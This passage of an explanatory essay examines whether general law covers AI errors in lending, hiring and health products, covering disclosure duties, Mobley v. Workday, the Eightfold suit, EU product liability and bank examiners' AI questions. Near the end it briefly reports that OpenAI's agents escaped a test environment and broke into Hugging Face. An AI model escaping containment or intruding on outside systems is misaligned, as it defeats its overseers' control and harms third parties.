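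The lender can satisfy this duty without helping the applicant much. When the language model misreads the applicant's monthly income of 3,000 as 2,700, the lender writes that the repayments are too high relative to income. That is the real reason for the refusal, and the official commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how the factor counted against the applicant. The applicant never learns that the limit is 40% or that the program recorded 2,700, and so can't tell that the true ratio of 37% should have passed. If the letter included the recorded income, the applicant would see the mistake immediately.

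A letter to one person also can't reveal a pattern. If the language model overlooks second jobs and the lender wrongly refuses 24 people, all 24 get the same sentence about repayments and income.

Refused applicants can sue for their losses and for up to $10,000 each in punitive damages. Federal agencies can also enforce the Act, but since 2025 they have retreated from disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even unintentionally. President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, and the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July. KPMG's *2025 Q4 Regulatory Recap* (2026) lists a CFPB proposal on disparate impact under the Act. Ncontracts' *September 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026) reports that the federal housing department and the Federal Trade Commission have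 also moved away from the theory, while Illinois has written it into state law.

The duty to give reasons remains in force despite this retreat. But misreading bank statements involves no intent to discriminate, so a federal agency that pursues only deliberate discrimination has little basis for acting. Even a disparate-impact claim would help the 24 applicants only if people with two jobs came disproportionately from a protected group, such as a particular race or sex.

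States have continued to bring cases. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. *Regulated Industry AI Compliance Overlay* cites the settlement as evidence that existing fair lending law covers AI underwriting without a new statute. A settlement sets no precedent, but the allegations show that technique matters little under such a law. The attorney general objected to both a variable in a statistical model (the default rate at the applicant's college) and a hand-written rule that rejected applicants without at least a green card.

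### Employment: when the vendor is the employer's agent

American employers generally don't have to explain why they rejected an applicant. They are liable for unlawful discrimination whatever tool they use, but it is less clear when the tool's supplier is also liable.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday systems and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

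In July 2024 a federal court in California let much of *Mobley v. Workday* proceed. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that the company could be the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated a traditional hiring task to Workday, whose software recommended some applicants and rejected others. The court distinguished such software from software that rigidly applies criteria the employer has set.

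A version of the line between software and model reappears in general law. A vendor that only ran the employer's fixed weights in the job program would have a decent argument that it wasn't the employer's agent. The argument would be much weaker for a vendor whose language model rated each candidate's fit from 1 to 5. The employer would be liable for unlawful discrimination in either case.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over who had used the platform since September 2020. Almost four years after he filed the case, it doesn't appear to have reached trial, and the rulings on agency assume his allegations are true. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for discrimination at work, supported the agent theory in 2024. In September 2025 it moved to close its pending disparate impact cases,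 so applicants with such claims mostly have to sue on their own.

### Eightfold and the right to see a report first

A suit filed in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, another supplier of hiring software, relies on a law that acts earlier. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs "consumer reports", which include reports that employers use in hiring and that describe a person's character or personal characteristics. The two plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathered information about applicants from outside their applications and scored their fit for a job from 0 to 5. Eightfold says it uses data from candidates and its customers, and denies scraping social media.

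If those scores are consumer reports, an employer needs the applicant's written permission before obtaining one. The employer must also give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it, and the applicant can dispute mistakes. In the job program, these rights could help the applicant who drops from 12th to 50th place because the language model misses a skill described in unusual words. The applicant could point out the omission before the employer filled the job.

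But the Act's own scope definition leaves gaps. It covers a company that assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply reports to others, so an employer that builds the job program itself owes none of these duties for its own scores. A vendor can also argue that it only supplies software and that the employer does the evaluating. A federal appeals court accepted that argument in 2019, holding that Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, did not become a consumer reporting agency by providing underwriting software. In 2024 guidance on hiring scores, the CFPB took a position closer to the plaintiffs' in that case, but it withdrew the guidance in May 2025.

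### Products: liability for injury, whatever the technique

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether or not it learns or infers. A hand-coded insulin formula with a unit error therefore falls under the same rules as a language model that recommends the wrong dose. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that harm occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The harm must be death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data, excluding property and data used only for work. A refused loan or a lost job doesn't count, so the directive could help the clinic's patients but not the people whom the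 lender and the employer wrongly turn away.

The directive might also cover a general chatbot that persuades someone with chest pain to stay at home. Medical device law probably doesn't, because the maker did not intend the chatbot for medical use, but a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The maker could reply that the harm came from information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. In the *Krone* case of 2021, decided under the previous directive, the EU Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. No ruling yet settles whether a chatbot's answer counts as information, like a newspaper column, or as the output of a defective product.

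The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. This second presumption depends on the specific laws that general law is supposed to replace. A patient injured by the clinic program could cite a breach of device law, but the chatbot's user might have no safety requirement to cite. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

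### Bank examiners ask without a definition

In June 2026 Reuters reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) says examiners ask what technical limits a bank places on its AI, how people review the output, who can step in if it fails and whether anyone can shut it down. They also ask whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the standards expected of the bank, and whether the software uses data it is not authorised to use.

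By October three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were also asking whether banks used Chinese models and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, attribute this to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Examiners can do all this even though SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, because their authority comes from the bank's activities. An examiner can ask who can stop the loan program without deciding whether it contains a model in the banking sense, and can ask the same about a hand-written rule that sends payments. According to Tolomia, examiners are extending existing tools for model risk, vendors and consumer protection to cover these systems, and so far have mainly been gathering facts.

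The reported questions are more about control and security than accuracy. A bank could answer them all well and still send the four wrong refusals, or the 24.

Examiners can require changes before a bank suffers large losses. Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* describes a 2026 rule on when they may issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank has to address. They can issue one for an actual violation of banking law, or for an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, which is a lower threshold than the one for an unsafe or unsound practice. But Ncontracts describes the rule as narrowing the standards at the OCC and the FDIC. Refusing 24 creditworthy people would barely affect a bank's finances, so an examiner would probably need to find a breach of credit law.

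### The states publish their own guide

State regulators have gone further in writing down their expectations. On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released an AI framework for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the framework sets out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

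The guide covers generative AI that federal model risk guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). State examiners can therefore use it at banks not covered by OCC Bulletin 2026-54, the framework for national banks. It also covers nonbank lenders, to which SR 26-2 doesn't apply. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that banks and nonbanks now face more concrete expectations for documenting how they use AI and protect consumers. How much the guide helps a refused applicant depends on whether each state's examiners use it and test actual decisions.

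### What banks lose in certainty

A bank that validated its scorecard under the 2011 guidance knew roughly what an examiner would want to see. With a language model, the bank may not learn whether its tests were good enough until an examiner reviews them, and a second examiner may judge them differently.

A contributor to American Banker supports removing a framework that fits language models badly, but objects to removing it without a replacement. Examiners will still ask how the bank tests and monitors generative AI, and who at the bank is independent enough to challenge it. The writer adds that the label "guidance" offers little comfort, since the Government Accountability Office concluded that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule for congressional review.

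The OCC's November framework reduces the uncertainty somewhat. Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that examiners shouldn't treat AI as a unique risk and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to set separate risk limits for it. Schroeder adds that banks typically follow such documents closely even though they aren't binding. Because of that habit, informal questions are more effective than their legal status suggests, but a bank may also spend heavily on something an examiner mentioned only once.

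In a May speech quoted by Tolomia, Federal Reserve Vice Chair Michelle Bowman acknowledged that existing frameworks may not be enough. She said regulators should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future".

### Why general law might be enough

Firms can't escape general law by redesigning a system as easily as they can escape a technical definition. Splitting the loan program into a language model and a calculator doesn't change the lender's duty to give reasons, and replacing a score with a written paragraph doesn't make a discriminatory rejection lawful. Challenges under general law also succeeded against two systems that most AI definitions would have missed. Robodebt was unlawful under ordinary social security legislation, and Michigan's claimants relied on the right to due process.

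Relying on existing law also avoids giving a firm two sets of duties for the same risk. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association wants federal baseline standards for AI that don't duplicate or contradict banks' existing risk management obligations. America's Credit Unions' *AI framework calls on regulators to address sector-specific uses* (2026) describes a similar approach by the White House, which asked Congress in March to override unduly burdensome state AI laws but let states, for the most part, keep enforcing their general laws.

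Liability can also encourage testing without a rule prescribing how to test. A lender that expects lawsuits over misread income has a reason to check its language model and can choose the cheapest method that works.

General laws can change, however. A bill in Congress, H.R. 4801, would let financial firms that use AI request waivers from civil rights, consumer and investor protection laws. The advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform published a coalition's objections in *More than 60 Civil Rights, Consumer, Labor, Technology Organizations Oppose Legislation* (2025). If such a bill passed, firms would have a reason to describe their software as AI instead of avoiding the label, and the dispute over definitions would return.

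### Why a lawsuit needs duties that came before it

Suppose one of the 24 wrongly refused applicants goes to court. The applicant needs to know what income the program recorded, and needs the files of other people with two jobs to show a pattern. If the lender didn't keep the language model's answers, or the supplier has since replaced the model, it may be impossible to reproduce the error.

Credit law requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and the recorded information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. That information probably includes the income figure the code used, but it doesn't clearly include the version of the language model or the instructions the model received. Lenders also have no general duty to run test files through the program before using it.

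The threat of a lawsuit may also be too small to make the lender run such tests voluntarily. Suppose 5% of the 24 applicants discover the error and sue, and each wins $10,000. The expected cost is:

24 × 5% × $10,000 = $12,000

If a proper test costs $50,000, the lender saves money by not testing. A single lawsuit on behalf of all 24 could cost it $240,000, but a lawyer would first have to find out that there were 24.

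Litigation is also slow. Almost nine years passed between the launch of MiDAS and the ruling that let claimants seek damages. A test before launch would probably have exposed the flaw.

Some officials who enforce general law don't think it is enough for AI. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately, warning of a potential threat to the financial system. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists their demands, which include federal oversight of safety testing and government-led responses to incidents, with public findings. They also want states to keep their power to oversee the industry.

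The attorneys general's letter supports duties that apply before harm occurs, but it is aimed mainly at companies that develop AI. It followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Congress could grant everything they asked for without requiring a lender to test how its program reads bank statements.

Specific duties can fail too. New York City requires bias audits, but it enforced the requirement so weakly that nobody knows how many employers should have published one. It is therefore more useful to compare duties that someone checks with lawsuits that someone can afford to bring. By that standard, three cheap duties have the clearest value: keeping the program's intermediate answers, testing it on real files, and telling people which facts it used. None of them needs a definition of AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity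 Act already imposes a form of the first and third on any lender, including one that works with pen and paper.

### What remains uncaught

The largest remaining gap is ordinary mistakes that affect people at random or according to a trait the law doesn't protect. Discrimination law doesn't treat driving a taxi or having two jobs as a protected trait, and product liability law doesn't compensate for a lost opportunity. Bank examiners may never notice errors too small to threaten the bank. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act helps most because it gives refused borrowers a reason they can question, but a reason without the underlying figure may not expose the mistake.

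General law is also hard to apply when it depends on a person's state of mind. The Illinois attorney general's office says the agents' conduct at Hugging Face would probably have been criminal if a human had done it. Crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and prosecutors may find neither in the employees who set up the test. Specific safety duties would help only if they covered a developer's internal tests as well as the products it sells.

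The rejected job applicant has the least protection. If the employer built the program itself, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives the applicant no right to see the score. A bias audit that compares sexes and ethnic groups won't detect that the program missed a skill because the applicant described it in unusual words. From January 2027, Colorado's law will let such applicants ask for human review. In most other states, the employer can rank a qualified applicant 50th without explaining why.
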